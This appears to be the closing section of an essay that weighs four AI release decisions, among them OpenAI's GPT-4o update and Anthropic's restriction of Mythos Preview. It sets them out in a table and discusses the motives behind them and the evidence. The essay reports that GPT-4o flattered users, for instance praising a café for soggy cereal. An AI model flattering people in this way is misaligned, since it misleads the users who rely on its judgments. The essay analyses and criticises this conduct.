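| Decision | Motive a critic could cite | Verdict on the claim | Verdict on the decision | Most useful missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launching the GPT-4o update | More daily users | Failed | A mistake, even on the evidence at the time | How often OpenAI overruled its testers, and how often they were right |
| Restricting Mythos Preview | Publicity | Holds for weakly defended networks, open for others | Reasonable | How Anthropic chose who got access |
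| Dropping the pledge to pause | Freedom to keep up with competitors | None possible on the argument from competition | None possible overall, though the new promise is weaker | What Anthropic thought a pause would cost |
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | Reputation | Believable, but only on trust | Reasonable | The model's test results |

Motives were easy to find in all four cases, so they don't explain why the verdicts differ. OpenAI stood to gain from calling GPT-4o better, and Anthropic from calling Mythos Preview dangerous. But AISI could have embarrassed Anthropic by finding that Mythos Preview was ordinary, whereas OpenAI's A/B test was unlikely to reveal that GPT-4o flattered users.

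The verdicts on the decisions depend more on how much harm waiting would have done. During a delay to either OpenAI model, users could have kept using an older version, so even a vague worry was a good enough reason to wait. Anthropic's pledge covered all its future models and could have required a pause of any length. That might have done great harm to the company and, if the argument from competition is right, to the world as well.

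The four cases were made public by companies or journalists, so they are not a fair sample of release decisions and may make mistakes look easier to correct than they are. OpenAI withdrew its update within days because anyone could see that ChatGPT was praising a café for soggy cereal. If the invented lab is wrong about its model and pathogens, ordinary users will not be able to tell.
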